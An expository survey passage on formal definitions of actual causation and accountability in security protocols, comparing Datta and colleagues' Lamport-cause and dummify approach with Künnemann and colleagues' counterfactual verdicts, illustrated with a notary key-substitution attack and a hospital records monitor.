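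*(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (2016) describes an adaptation of Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation to concurrent systems, with an added condition that tests whether the order of certain events is itself causal.

Sometimes a log does not show the real order of events. Lamport imagines someone who issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on another computer. The system may put the second request first, because the telephone call is not among its messages. To prevent this, Lamport suggests that either the caller give the friend the timestamp of the first request, so that the second gets a later one, or the computers keep physical clocks that agree closely enough.

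A more general repair than passing on the timestamp would be to have the parties exchange a message wherever the order of their actions matters. If the paying clerk had to receive the approval before paying, an investigator could tell from a log of the run whether it had done so.

The theorem also leaves out failures that can't be detected in any finite stretch of execution. For example, suppose a user's request must eventually get an answer, and the request has reached the server but the scheduler never lets the server run. Whichever part of the log the analyst picks, some continuation lets the server run and answer the request, so no part is sufficient for the violation.

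The definition can still succeed in such a case, but only by luck. If an attacker intercepted the only request and did nothing with it, no continuation could produce an answer, so the exchange in which the attacker took the request would meet both conditions. Some later protocols use other means to deal with failures to make progress.

### The notary log with eight parties

In the cluttered attack, the server sends its public key to the adversary, then receives the second user's message at line 3 and replies at line 4. It then receives the encrypted password at line 5 and enters the adversary in the access table at line 8. The second user contacts the third only after getting the server's reply.

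The entry ⟨Server, 8⟩ is the only step that can violate the property, so the Lamport cause is that step and its past.

| Party | Entries in the log | Entries in the Lamport cause |
|---|---|---|
| User | 10 | 10 |
| Adversary | 8 | 8 |
| Server | 8 | 8 |
| Each of the three notaries | 2 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 |
| Third user | 2 | 0 |
| **Different entries in all** | **22** | **20** |

The columns add up to more than the totals because each exchange appears in the records of two parties.

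These twenty entries are sufficient because any trace that repeats them includes the server's line 8, with the name that the adversary put in its message at line 8 of its own program. That name is always the adversary's, because it is hard-coded in the program. The entries are also minimal, because any smaller projected prefix lacks the server's last step, and a trace that stops before that step has nobody in the access table.

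The smallest sufficient part of the log leaves out the third user and the second user's last two steps. It does so even if the two users' exchange came before the break-in, because no chain of messages leads from that exchange to the server's last line. Under closure, both users were suspects. The separate group that Datta and colleagues add in an appendix is left out here, as it was under closure.

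The second user's exchange with the server stays in the cause. Its contents didn't matter, but the server could reach line 5 only after someone had sent it a message at line 3 and received its reply at line 4. The reply is included because the server has to wait until someone receives it.

This is a modest reduction for a log that someone cluttered on purpose. On a busy server whose program handles one customer after another, the first stage would clear the customers who came after the break-in but keep everyone whose messages the server handled beforehand. It would also keep all three notaries, because the user had to wait for the third answer.

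## Separating causes from steps that only let others continue, May 2015

The Lamport cause of the notary attack includes the third notary's answer because the user had to wait for it, although two lies already made a majority. In the second phase of the May definition, Datta and colleagues remove steps like this one, which others needed to continue but whose returned values made no difference to the violation. They call these steps progress enablers. The remaining steps are the actual cause.

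### Four lines, two of which matter

A Lamport cause can leave steps out only from the end of a party's record. That is why it contained all four lines of the program

$$x = 1;\quad y = 2;\quad z = 3;\quad \mathrm{send}(x)$$

under the rule that nobody may send the value 1. The second phase can also take lines out of the middle. The analyst chooses some lines to keep, lets the others return arbitrary values, and checks whether the program still breaks the rule.

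| Lines kept | What the program does | Does it always send 1? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Sends 1 | Yes |
| First and last | Sends 1; *y* and *z* have arbitrary values that no line uses | Yes |
| Last only | Sends an arbitrary value | No |
| First only | Sends nothing | No |

The first and last lines are enough for the violation and neither is enough alone, so they are the actual cause.

### Removing an action without stopping the program

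The analyst can't simply delete an action, because later lines may use the value it returns. If the analyst deleted the user's line 8, which receives the third notary's answer, the majority check would refer to a variable with no value. If the analyst deleted only the notary's side of the exchange, the user would wait at line 8 forever.

Datta and colleagues therefore remove both sides and write a substitute into the rest of the program. Their transformation, dummify, takes the log entries to keep, $a_d$, and a function *f* that supplies a term *f*(*i*, *b*) for line *b* of party *i*. It rewrites every line that does not appear in $a_d$:

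$$(b : x = \mathrm{send}(t));\, e \;\;\longmapsto\;\; e[0/x]$$

$$(b : x = \alpha);\, e \;\;\longmapsto\;\; e[f(i,b)/x] \quad \text{for any other action } \alpha$$

Here *e* is the rest of the program, and *e*[*v*/*x*] is *e* with *v* in place of *x*. A send always returns 0, so it needs no arbitrary substitute. Because the substitutes have no side effects, a removed line can't write to the server's access table.

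The transformation keeps checks in the program and doesn't renumber the remaining lines. Because log entries refer to line numbers, this avoids the mismatch that would have arisen in the January version if a norm had replaced a lying notary's program. Datta and colleagues point out that a security property can be written to depend on line numbers, but for any other property, renumbering the lines doesn't affect which actions are causes.

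The definition requires the violation to recur for every *f* because a single choice could be misleading. In the four-line program, the first line would look irrelevant if its substitute happened to be 1. Using the recorded values as substitutes would be worse. In the notary attack, the analyst could then remove everything except the server's line 8, because *f* would supply the correct hash and the adversary's name. The server's last step would seem to have caused the break-in by itself.

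### The conditions for an actual cause

A log *l′* is a projected sublog of *l*, written $l' \sqsubseteq_p l$, if

$$\forall i \in I: \quad l'|_i \text{ is a subsequence of } l|_i$$

A subsequence may have gaps, whereas a prefix may not. An exchange still stays or goes for both parties at once.

Let *l* be a Lamport cause of a violation, and let $a_d \sqsubseteq_p l$. Then $a_d$ is an actual cause if it meets two conditions.

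1. **Sufficiency.** For every *f*, let $\mathcal C'_0 = \mathrm{dummify}(I, \mathcal A, \Sigma, a_d, f)$ and

$$T = \{\, t' \mid t' \text{ starts from } \mathcal C'_0 \text{ and } a_d \sqsubseteq_p \log(t') \,\}$$

   Then $T \neq \varnothing$ and $T \subseteq \varphi_V$.

2. **Minimality.** No proper sublog of $a_d$ satisfies the sufficiency condition.

Only the lines in $a_d$ remain, and without loops each can run only once. A trace in *T* therefore contains exactly the entries of $a_d$, perhaps in a different order. The analyst just has to show that, for every *f*, these steps can all run and the property has failed by the time they finish.

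The verdict on the notaries depends on the requirement that *T* not be empty. If the analyst keeps only one notary's answer, and *f* makes the other two name the key's true owner, the user's check fails and the user stops. No trace can then contain the user's later steps, so *T* is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, including $\varphi_V$. Without the requirement, this candidate would pass merely because no trace fits it, which is the same flaw that the 2010 trace rules had.

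The requirement also makes it unnecessary to decide what the adversary would have done if the user had refused the key, a question on which the trace-based methods differed. If the user refuses, the kept steps can't all happen, so the candidate fails whatever the adversary does next.

More than one set of actions can meet both conditions. Each such set is an independent cause, and if it has several members, they are a joint cause. To name parties instead of actions, Datta and colleagues collect everyone who appears in the set:

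$$X = \{\, i \in I \mid i \text{ appears in } a_d \,\}$$

They call *X* a program cause.

### Why an actual cause always exists

Every Lamport cause *l* of a violation contains at least one actual cause if the property is a reordering-closed safety property. This is the second half of the existence theorem, and the proof shows that *l* itself passes the sufficiency test.

1. Let $a_d = l$. For each party, *l* contains an initial stretch of its steps, so the transformation leaves that stretch alone and removes only what comes later.
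2. Let $t_0$ be a trace that runs the steps of *l* and then stops. The original programs can produce it. So can the transformed ones, because the two sets of programs are the same up to that point. *T* is therefore not empty.
3. Because *l* is a Lamport cause, every trace of the original programs that contains *l* is a violation, and $t_0$ is one of these.
4. Take any other trace *t′* in *T*. It contains all of *l*, and the transformed programs have no further actions to run, so every party has the same record in *t′* as in $t_0$. The two traces differ at most in the order of unrelated steps. Since the property is reordering-closed, *t′* is a violation too.

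A finite log has finitely many sublogs, so at least one sublog that passes the test contains no smaller sublog that passes, and is therefore an actual cause.

The published proof differs in two details. It allows for steps after *l* and uses the safety property to show that they cannot undo the violation, which would matter in a richer language. It also uses the whole recorded trace as the example in step 2, which is a small slip because the transformed programs can't produce anything after *l*.

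The theorem does not ensure that the causes include every program that could have produced the violation. In the example with the backup server, East posts a file, and West, the backup, waits for a message from East before posting the same file. The Lamport cause is East's post alone, and the second phase can't add West's post back because it only removes steps. If an analyst skipped the first phase and applied the second to the whole log, West's post would be a second independent cause, since West would still publish the file without East's message.

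### The notary log with eight parties

The Lamport cause of the cluttered notary attack has twenty entries, so it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sublogs if we ignore order. Datta and colleagues avoid having to test each one by proposing a set of entries, showing that it is sufficient, and then showing that each part of it is needed.

They remove the two exchanges between the user and the third notary and the two between the server and the second user. The transformation then changes the programs as follows:

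| Party | Lines removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | 5 and 8 | The third answer becomes an arbitrary term |
| Third notary | All | It does nothing |
| Server | 3 and 4 | It goes straight from line 2 to line 5 |
| Second and third users | All | They do nothing |

The user still sends the adversary's key to the first two notaries and receives their answers at lines 6 and 7. Line 8 is gone, so the user doesn't wait there. The first two answers make a majority, so the check passes whatever *f* supplies as the third. The user then encrypts the password and sends it to the adversary, as before.

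The server never used the second user's message, so skipping lines 3 and 4 doesn't affect the server. It receives the adversary's message at line 5, finds that the password is correct and enters the adversary in the access table. The sixteen remaining entries are therefore sufficient.

Working backwards from the server's line 8, the only step that can add anyone to the table, helps show why no more of the attack can be removed.

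- **The server's check.** The server reaches line 8 only if the hash from line 7 matches the stored one. An arbitrary value at line 5, 6 or 7 could make the check fail, so all three lines stay. So does the adversary's line 8, which is the other side of the exchange at line 5.
- **The adversary's message.** The adversary needs the server's key from line 6 and the password, which it receives at line 3 and decrypts at line 4. Line 7 encrypts the password together with the adversary's own name. If any of these returned something else, the server might receive a message that it could not decrypt or a password that was wrong.
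- **The user's password.** The user sends the password at line 10, having encrypted it at line 9 with the key that the adversary supplied. With an arbitrary key, the adversary might not be able to read the message.
- **The majority.** The user reaches line 9 only if two notaries vouch for the key. Suppose the second notary's answer goes as well as the third's. *f* can then make both substitutes name the true owner, which leaves one vote for the server. The user stops, and the adversary never gets the password.

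The answers from two notaries must therefore stay, and so must the user's requests to them, because each notary signs a statement about whatever key it received.

The same argument works for any two of the three notaries, so there are three independent causes. Each consists of actions by the adversary, the user, the server and two notaries, the same three sets of parties as in January. The third notary's answer is a progress enabler relative to the cause that omits it, but it is part of the other two causes. Whether a step is a progress enabler therefore depends on which cause is being considered.

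In all, the second phase removes four entries from the Lamport cause:

| Party | Entries in the Lamport cause | Entries in the cause with the first two notaries |
|---|---|---|
| User | 10 | 8 |
| Adversary | 8 | 8 |
| Server | 8 | 6 |
| First notary | 2 | 2 |
| Second notary | 2 | 2 |
| Third notary | 2 | 0 |
| Second user | 2 | 0 |
| **Different entries in all** | **20** | **16** |

As before, the columns count each exchange twice.

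Datta and colleagues admit in a parenthesis that one of the sixteen entries, the server's line 1, should not be in the cause for the program as printed. At that line, the server receives the adversary's access request and ignores its contents, so nothing later depends on the value. They explain that the printed program simplifies the real protocol, in which the request contains a fresh random number whose value affects whether the run can reach the server's last line.

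The user's opening request has the same problem, because the adversary receives it at line 1 of its program and ignores it too. In the full version, the request also contains a random number, which the adversary must return with its false key. Strictly, then, the cause in the printed program has fourteen entries. The three sets of parties don't change, because the user, the adversary and the server all take other steps that matter.

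### Small sets of actions, larger sets of parties

The minimality condition applies to actions, so one program cause can include parties that another omits. This doesn't happen in the notary attack as written, but it can if the user's program reaches the same decision in a different way.

Suppose that instead of counting, the program computes each of the four possible majorities on its own line and passes the check if any is true. In the attack, "all three" is true and the other majorities, such as "only the first and second", are false.

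The first two notaries still belong to a cause without the third, but that cause must now include two of the new lines, "all three" and "only the first and second", because one of them is true whatever the third notary answers. A fourth cause contains all three notaries and, of the new lines, only "all three". This cause is minimal. If one notary's answer became arbitrary, "all three" could be false, and so could the other three results, since the cause leaves out their lines. It also contains none of the other causes, because each of them needs a line that it lacks.

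The fourth cause includes all six parties to the attack, while each of the other three includes only five. A similar rewriting changed the verdict under Halpern's 2015 definition. The effect here is smaller because the original three sets of parties remain, and an investigator could discard any set that contains another, although the definition does not require this.

### Whether a message arrives and what it contains

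The second phase resembles a test from information-flow security, a field that studies whether secrets can influence what an outsider observes. Its basic requirement, noninterference, says that changing a program's secret input must not change its public output. If *p*(*s*, *u*) is the public output for secret input *s* and public input *u*, the requirement is

$$\forall s, s', u: \quad p(s,u) = p(s',u)$$

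The sufficiency condition resembles noninterference, with the removed values in place of the secret and the violation in place of the output. The violation must occur whatever the removed values are. But noninterference covers every run of a program, while the sufficiency condition requires the kept steps to match the exchanges in one recorded run.

Steps can each be irrelevant in this sense without being irrelevant as a group. Any one notary's answer is irrelevant if the other two stay, but no two answers are irrelevant together. An analyst who tested each answer separately and discarded every one that seemed irrelevant would discard all three.

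Datta and colleagues see the closest connection to security definitions that treat the presence of an input separately from its content. *Securing interactive programs* (Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld, 2012) developed such a framework. Earlier research had assumed that a program's environment is always ready to supply the next input. Rafnsson and colleagues point out that a program secure under that assumption can still reveal whether an input arrived, and that when programs run concurrently, such leaks can grow to expose a whole secret.

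The second phase similarly assumes that when the analyst removes a receive line, the program carries on as though some message had arrived. A message can therefore be part of a cause because of its content, but not merely because it arrived. This is the right result for the third notary, since any answer would have let the user continue.

In other cases, a message does harm just by arriving. Suppose a server's norm is to wait for a message, ignore its content and then publish the answers to an exam. Everyone else's norm is to send the server nothing, and the security property is that the answers stay private. A student sends an empty message, and the server publishes the answers. The Lamport cause contains both steps. In the second phase, the analyst can remove the exchange, because without it the server goes straight to publishing. The actual cause is then the server's last step alone, which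 leaves out the student, the only party that broke its norm. Under the but-for test, the student would have been included.

The student becomes part of the cause if the server checks what it receives, for instance by requiring a particular code word. An arbitrary substitute could then fail the check, so the exchange has to stay in the cause. Many security protocols check messages this way, which limits the problem. Such checks also explain the stray entry at the server's line 1. The access request is left out of the cause when the programs ignore its content, but included when they compare random numbers.

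A structural-equation model can keep both kinds of dependence if it has separate variables for whether a notary answers and what it signs. The second phase keeps the lies and discards the acts of answering, even if an investigator cares about them.

Causal methods can also help analyse information flow. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves a connection between information-flow analysis and causality, and uses it to design experiments and a statistical method for analysing the results. Repeated experiments suit questions about what a system does in general, but an investigator of a single break-in has only one log and must get the counterfactual traces from the programs.

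### Branches, missing code and proofs by hand

Getting those traces requires the code of every party that might belong to a cause, including the adversary. The argument about the notary log relies on knowing that the adversary's line 7 puts its own name in the message and line 8 forwards whatever line 7 produced. A log of labels doesn't show either fact. Datta and colleagues leave to future work the case where an investigator has only evidence of some of a deviant's actions.

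The programs also cannot branch, whereas a real user's program might respond to a failed check by asking a fourth notary or warning its owner. If programs could branch, an arbitrary substitute could send one down a path that the log never recorded, and the analyst would need a rule for lines that exist on only one of the two paths. Datta and colleagues do not give a version of dummify for a language with branches.

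Künnemann and colleagues took up the problem in their 2019 work on control flow, which builds on causal notions from security research. They start from a definition of sufficient cause for structural equations. Besides requiring that the cause and the outcome both occurred and that the cause is minimal, it requires

$$(M,\vec u) \models [(\mathcal V \setminus \vec X) \leftarrow \vec z\,]\,\varphi \quad \text{for all } \vec z$$

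where $\mathcal V$ contains all the endogenous variables. The outcome has to occur whatever values the variables outside the cause take, much as a violation has to recur for every *f*.

They then add variables that record which points in a program the run has reached. In the story of the bodyguard's needless antidote, the model first branches on whether there is poison. The antidote can matter only on the branch with poison, which the actual run never entered. This lets them handle the case without ranking worlds by normality. They assume that the branching itself works correctly, and they say that Datta and colleagues assume this too.

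The need to prove sufficiency is a practical obstacle even for straight-line programs. Testing particular values cannot establish it, because *f* ranges over infinitely many terms. The proof for the third notary is short, because the only thing that matters about the substitute is whether it names the server, and the check passes either way. Datta and colleagues chose to work with programs partly so that investigators could use established ways of reasoning about code, such as invariants (facts that stay true throughout a run). They did both of their analyses by hand, one for the eight-party log and one for a fuller version with eleven parties and random numbers. Another protocol, or even another attack on this one, would need its own proof.

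## From cause to blame: honest causes and harmless deviants, 2015 to 2019

The user in the notary attack follows its norm from start to finish, yet it is part of all three causes of the break-in, because it encrypted the password with the false key and sent it to the adversary. Datta and colleagues accept this result, saying that an honest party can be an actual cause, in both the ordinary and the philosophical sense of the word, but should not be blamed for the violation. An investigator who wants to punish someone therefore has to narrow the list of causes further.

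### Removing honest parties and harmless deviants

Datta and colleagues sketch a filter for this purpose, which takes a program cause *X* and removes every party that ran its norm. In the original attack, it removes the user and the server.

In the cluttered attack, the server is a deviant because it answered the second user's message. The answer played no part in the break-in, so the filter has a second rule. Let $a_d$ be the actual cause from which the analyst obtained *X*, and let $\mathcal A(i)$ and $\mathcal N(i)$ be party *i*'s actual program and its norm. A party in *X* is a harmless deviant if

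$$\mathcal A(i) \neq \mathcal N(i) \quad\text{and}\quad a_d|_i \text{ is a prefix of } \mathcal N(i)$$

In words, the party broke its norm, but the steps of its program that mattered are exactly the first steps of its norm, so its deviation lies elsewhere. To compare a log's line numbers with a norm's actions, the analyst has to look up the action at each line and ignore the numbering. For the server, the comparison gives the following result.

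| Server's step in the cause | Line in its actual program | Line in its norm |
|---|---|---|
| Receives an access request | 1 | 1 |
| Sends its public key | 2 | 2 |
| Receives the encrypted password | 5 | 3 |
| Decrypts it | 6 | 4 |
| Computes the hash | 7 | 5 |
| Enters a name in the access table | 8 | 6 |

Lines 3 and 4 of the actual program, the exchange with the second user, were excluded as progress enablers. The remaining lines match the entire norm, so the filter removes the server.

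The filter keeps the adversary because its norm is empty, so any step it takes goes beyond that norm. It also keeps the lying notaries. A notary's norm is to receive a key and then look up its owner, but each lying notary signed a statement right after receiving the key. This leaves three combinations, each consisting of the adversary and two notaries.

### Sound but not complete

Datta and colleagues describe the rule for harmless deviants as sound but not complete. Every party the rule clears is harmless, but it may fail to clear some others that are also harmless.

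A simple example of such a party would be a user who follows its norm but also sends a greeting to a friend after sending the password. The user is now a deviant, so the filter can no longer remove it for being honest. The second rule doesn't remove the user either, because in the cause with the first two notaries, the user's steps leave out lines 5 and 8, its exchange with the third notary. The norm includes both lines, so the steps that mattered are not a prefix of the norm, and the user stays on the list of parties to blame.

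The rule also clears the server, but only in the fuller protocol with random numbers. In the printed program, the server's line 1 doesn't strictly belong in the cause. Without that line, the server's part of the cause begins with sending a key, while its norm begins with receiving a request.

Allowing gaps, so that the steps that mattered only had to appear in the norm in the right order, would clear both the user and the server, but it would also clear parties whose offence was to leave something out. Suppose a clerk's norm is to delete the patient's name from a stored file and then publish the file, and the clerk publishes it without deleting the name. Publishing, the step that mattered, appears in the norm, so the relaxed rule would clear the clerk. The prefix rule correctly does not, because publishing isn't the first step in the norm.

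Even the prefix rule can fail when a program omits a check, because checks leave no entry in the log. The server's norm compares the password's hash with a stored value just before it enters a name in the table. To clear the server, the rule has to skip this check in the norm. Suppose a simpler server's norm is to receive a request, check that it comes from the account's owner and grant access. A deviant server omits the check and lets a stranger in. The steps that mattered, receiving the request and granting access, match the norm once we skip the check, so the rule would classify this server as harmless even though omitting the check let the stranger in. To be sound, the rule would also have to compare the checks in the two programs, which an investigator with the code could do.

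### Intention and foreseeability

Even a flawless filter would not determine who deserves blame. Datta and colleagues point out that most theories of blame in law and social psychology combine causation with intention and foreseeability. People can also deserve blame for harm they did not directly cause, for instance if they were responsible for someone else's conduct.

Suppose an intruder had replaced the first notary's software before the attack. The filter would return the same sets as if the notary's operator had planned the lie, but a court would want to know what the operator knew or ought to have noticed. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame could consider the operator's beliefs, but not intention. Datta and colleagues say that an accurate account of blame needs a richer model than theirs, and offer causation as one component of it.

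How much this matters depends on the consequences of the verdict. Künnemann and colleagues (2021) also distinguish accountability in protocols from legal blame, which requires intent and foreseeability. The punishments they consider include lawsuits, but also publishing a party's name, damaging its reputation or excluding it from later runs. Excluding the notary with the replaced software would be sensible even if its operator had done nothing wrong.

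### Is the filter too strict?

Künnemann and colleagues criticise the filter in the same 2021 paper, using the example of a server that distributes public keys. An attack may depend on those keys, which makes the server a cause even if it never deviated from the protocol. They say that Datta and colleagues would blame the server unless it had followed the protocol exactly, which they call "overly strict" because a deviation may have nothing to do with the attack. They add that the filter again requires complete monitoring.

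The first complaint is fair for many deviations, but not for all. The rule for harmless deviants is meant to clear parties that broke the protocol in irrelevant ways, and it clears the server in the example for which Datta and colleagues designed it. But it does not clear a user who deviates by sending a friend a greeting.

The complaint about monitoring is stronger. The filter needs each party's code again to check whether the party deviated, and a guilty party may not provide it. A definition of who caused a violation may refer to facts that no judge can observe, as long as a protocol can make the guilty parties leave enough evidence. But such evidence is more likely to show that a party signed something it should not have than to reveal each line of its program.

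### Deviation itself as the cause

In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) treat the fact that certain parties deviated at all as the potential cause, which avoids comparing individual steps. A set of parties *S* causes a violation if it meets three conditions.

- **SC1.** A violation occurred, and the parties in *S* deviated.
- **SC2.** If all the other deviants had behaved honestly, the same violation would still have occurred.
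- **SC3.** No proper subset of *S* meets SC1 and SC2.

Their example is a secret-sharing scheme, which divides a secret into shares so that any two holders can reconstruct it. If *A* and *B* pool their shares and expose the secret, {*A*, *B*} is a joint cause, because neither could have exposed it alone. If *A* also exposes a different secret with *C* in another session, {*A*, *C*} is a second, independent cause.

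SC1 excludes honest parties from every cause, so there is no need to filter out the user afterwards. SC2 resembles the sufficiency condition in the withdrawn January 2015 paper, but omits that paper's closure condition.

The formal version assumes that a single adversary controls the network and every dishonest party, as most tools for checking protocols do. (Deviants without a common controller raise separate problems.) The adversary corrupts a party by obtaining its secrets, and can then act in its name. Write corrupted(*t*) for the parties that the adversary has corrupted in trace *t*, and let φ be the security property. The a posteriori verdict is

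$$\mathrm{apv}(t) = \{\, S \mid t \models \neg\varphi \text{ and } S \text{ is minimal such that } \exists t' : r(t,t') \wedge \mathrm{corrupted}(t') = S \wedge t' \models \neg\varphi \,\}$$

Here *t′* is a counterfactual trace, and *r* is the counterfactual relation, which says which counterfactual traces the analyst may compare with *t*. It must be reflexive and transitive. It must also satisfy

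$$r(t,t') \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{corrupted}(t') \subseteq \mathrm{corrupted}(t)$$

so that the verdict cannot name anyone who stayed honest.

The verdict is a set of sets, which is empty if there was no violation. If the norms permit a violation and the relation admits the trace that shows this, the verdict is {∅}, meaning that there was a violation but no culprit. Datta and colleagues rule out this case by requiring the norms to be safe.

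The January 2015 definition required the violation to recur in every trace consistent with the log, with the suspects running the programs they had actually run. This formula requires only a single trace *t′*, in which the corrupted parties may do anything the relation allows. The formula therefore tests whether the parties in *S* could have produced a violation by themselves. How closely that corresponds to what they did depends entirely on *r*.

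### The verdict on the notary attack

Künnemann and colleagues do not apply their verdict to the notaries, so the following calculation is new. It uses the weakest relation they allow, under which *t′* may be any trace whose corrupted parties are all also corrupted in *t*. It also assumes that the user can tell which notary signed each answer and that nobody can guess the password.

In the original attack, the three notaries are corrupted. The adversary who posed as the server is now the network and doesn't count as a party.

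| Corrupted in *t′* | Can a stranger get into the account? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No, since the user rejects any false key |
| One notary | No, since the other two name the key's true owner |
| Two notaries | Yes, since two lies make a majority |
| All three | Yes, but the set is not minimal |

The verdict is therefore

$$\mathrm{apv}(t) = \{\{N_1,N_2\},\{N_1,N_3\},\{N_2,N_3\}\}$$

The filter leaves these notaries but not the adversary. Listing the adversary as a party with an empty norm would not change this, because two corrupted notaries could have intercepted the user's request, supplied a false key and used the password themselves. A set that also contained the adversary would therefore not be minimal.

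The cluttered attack gives a stranger result. The server and the second user are deviants there, so the model has to treat them as corrupted. The second user can't get anyone into the account, but the server can. It holds the private key that decrypts the user's password, and it controls the access table. Hence

$$\mathrm{apv}(t) = \{\{\mathrm{Server}\},\{N_1,N_2\},\{N_1,N_3\},\{N_2,N_3\}\}$$

| | Original attack | Cluttered attack |
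|---|---|---|
| Program causes | Adversary, user, server and any two notaries | The same |
| After the filter | Adversary and any two notaries | The same |
| A posteriori verdict, weakest relation | Any two notaries | Any two notaries; the server alone |

The only thing the server did wrong was answer a stray message. It is included in the verdict because a corrupted server *could* have let a stranger in. On this log, the weakest relation is harsher than the filter that Künnemann and colleagues later called overly strict.

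### The doctor and the chief of medicine

Künnemann and colleagues use a hospital example to explain why the relation matters. A central monitor controls access to patient records. Refusing unusual requests could be dangerous in an emergency, so the monitor carries out any request with a valid signature and logs it. The security property is that the monitor never carries out an exceptional request, such as a doctor's request for the file of another doctor's patient, and the doctors' norm is never to send one.

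If two doctors each sign an exceptional request, the verdict is {{*D*₁}, {*D*₂}}. Künnemann and colleagues say that a third doctor, who is corrupted but signs nothing, doesn't appear in it. This is clearly right, but the weakest relation doesn't give this verdict, for the same reason as with the server. The third doctor could also have signed an exceptional request alone, so there is a suitable *t′* in which only that doctor is corrupted.

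They then add a second way to make requests, in which a doctor signs a request and the chief of medicine approves it. Suppose a doctor and the chief collude to get an exceptional request through in this way. Under the weakest relation, the verdict is {{*D*₁}}, not the {{*D*₁, *C*}} one would expect given that both signed. The doctor could have sent the same request directly, without the chief's approval, and that possibility counts as a counterfactual trace in which the doctor alone causes a violation. The pair is therefore not minimal, and the chief is left out of the verdict.

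Künnemann and colleagues give the natural reply, "But that is not what happened!" The direct request is a different course of events, so a suitable relation has to exclude it.

### Three counterfactual relations

They consider three relations. The weakest, $r_w$, is the one used so far. They recommend it for protocols in which collusion is not an issue, so that each cause contains a single party. The case of the third doctor suggests that $r_w$ should be used with care even in those protocols.

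The second relation, $r_c$, requires similar control flow, meaning that the programs take the same path through their code. It applies only to trusted parties, which the adversary can never corrupt. A corrupted party has no control flow in this model, because the adversary simply chooses which messages to send. In practice, the modeller places markers in the trusted parties' programs, by default one on each path, and

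$$r_c(t,t') \iff \text{every marker in } t \text{ equals every marker in } t'$$

The hospital's monitor has one marker for direct requests and another for requests the chief has approved. The recorded run contains the second marker. Neither the doctor nor the chief can reach that marker without the other's signature, so the verdict is {{*D*₁, *C*}}.

The third relation, $r_k$, requires the same kind of violation. It comes from criminal law, where a shot fails the but-for test if the victim had already taken a lethal poison and would have died anyway. The shot passes if the prosecutor describes the event as death by shooting, since the poison would not have caused that. In a protocol, the description could include the session, the parties involved or other details of the violation. Künnemann and colleagues regard this relation as informal and dependent on intuition, so they leave it out of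 their analysis.

An appendix shows how to make part of it precise. Suppose the property is that nobody performs an action on an object without an earlier request for it. The modeller can then count two violations as the same if they involve the same action and the same object, whoever performed the action. This works when particular events in the programs identify every possible violation.

The next table applies the three relations to both examples. The notary entries are again new calculations, and those in the second row assume that the user is the trusted party.

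| Relation | Doctor and chief | Cluttered notary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | The doctor alone | Any two notaries; the server alone |
| Same control flow | The doctor and the chief together | Any two notaries; the server alone |
| Same kind of violation | The doctor and the chief together, if the chief's approval is part of the description | Any two notaries, if the false key is part of the description |

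Control flow doesn't clear the server. When only the server is corrupted, the user receives the real key, finds a majority and sends the password, so the user's program follows the same path as in the attack. Describing the violation as a break-in through a false key does exclude that trace, because the user would never accept a false key with three honest notaries. The informal relation therefore gives the better answer for this attack.

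The choice of markers also affects the verdict. If the monitor's programmer had checked both kinds of request with one routine and one marker, the doctor's direct request would count again and the chief would not be blamed. Künnemann and colleagues let the modeller place the markers by hand because the paths in a model need not match those in the real software. Two modellers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same run, as they can when they choose different variables for structural equations.

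Long runs are also difficult to handle. If a monitor handles one direct request and one approved request in the same run, the trace contains two different markers and is not even related to itself. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by placing markers only where the monitor acts on forbidden requests and by identifying who caused the *first* violation. They also consider numbering the markers and comparing them one by one, but say it is unclear whether a counterfactual trace must pass them in the same order.

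### How much of the path to preserve

The 2019 paper on control flow examines the same idea in structural equations, using its variables for the points that a run has reached. Künnemann and colleagues keep every point that the actual run did not reach out of reach in the counterfactual runs as well. Let *U* be the variables for the unreached points and *D* the variables that hold data. A set $\vec X$ of data variables is then sufficient for the outcome φ if

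$$(M,\vec u) \models [\,U \leftarrow \bot,\; (D \setminus \vec X) \leftarrow \vec z\,]\,\varphi \quad\text{for all } \vec z$$

where ⊥ means "not reached". The other conditions for a sufficient cause don't change.

The victim who is poisoned and then shot never reaches the point at which the poison takes effect, so the shot is the cause and the poison isn't part of it. A lawyer gets the same answer by calling the outcome death by shooting. Here the outcome is still just death, and the answer comes from describing in more detail how it came about.

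The definition above lets a counterfactual run stop short of points that the actual run reached. Künnemann and colleagues justify this with an example in which *A* and *B* vote for the same option, and a result is announced only if their votes agree. If counterfactual runs had to reproduce the whole path, including the agreement, *B*'s vote could never change while *A*'s stayed the same, so *A*'s vote alone would seem sufficient for the announcement. Under the definition, *B* may vote differently, which prevents the announcement, so both votes belong to the cause.

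They say that this example led them to depart from Datta and colleagues, whose definition fixes the control flow by requiring the same line numbers to recur. But the example probably doesn't count against the published definition. If the analyst replaces *B*'s vote with an arbitrary value, some values make the agreement check fail, and then no trace can contain the announcement. Datta and colleagues reject a candidate cause if any choice of values leaves no such trace, so their definition also keeps both votes in the cause.

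In another example, a couple have agreed to attend a concert but can't remember whether it was Bach or Stravinsky. A note in their calendar says Bach, so both choose Bach, and they take the train together because they are going to the same place. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the word "Bach" on the note is a cause of their travelling together. The analyst can freeze one partner's choice at Bach and change the note, which sends the other partner to Stravinsky, so they no longer travel together. Yet the word doesn't seem to be a cause, since they would also have travelled together if the note had said "Stravinsky".

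Künnemann and colleagues conclude that an analyst should freeze only control-flow variables. They observe that when freezing gives sensible answers in Halpern's examples, the frozen variables describe the mechanism that led to the outcome, such as whether Billy's stone hit the bottle. Freezing data, as with the partner's choice of concert, can separate values that always change together in reality.

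## Parties that deviate independently and communicate in private, 2018 to 2021

The a posteriori verdict assumes that one adversary controls the network and every corrupted party. Real deviants are often separate people or companies that each choose their own program, and some of them may be in contact with one another. *Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, February 2018) showed that if deviants can communicate privately, a judge cannot always identify exactly the parties that caused a violation. The revised version, *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (2021), also explains what the single-adversary assumption leaves out.

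For many security questions, it is safe to assume that a single adversary controls all the corrupted parties. If an adversary who holds all their keys can't extract a secret, then corrupted parties who don't cooperate can't extract it either. Künnemann and colleagues rely on this argument in their work on automated verification.

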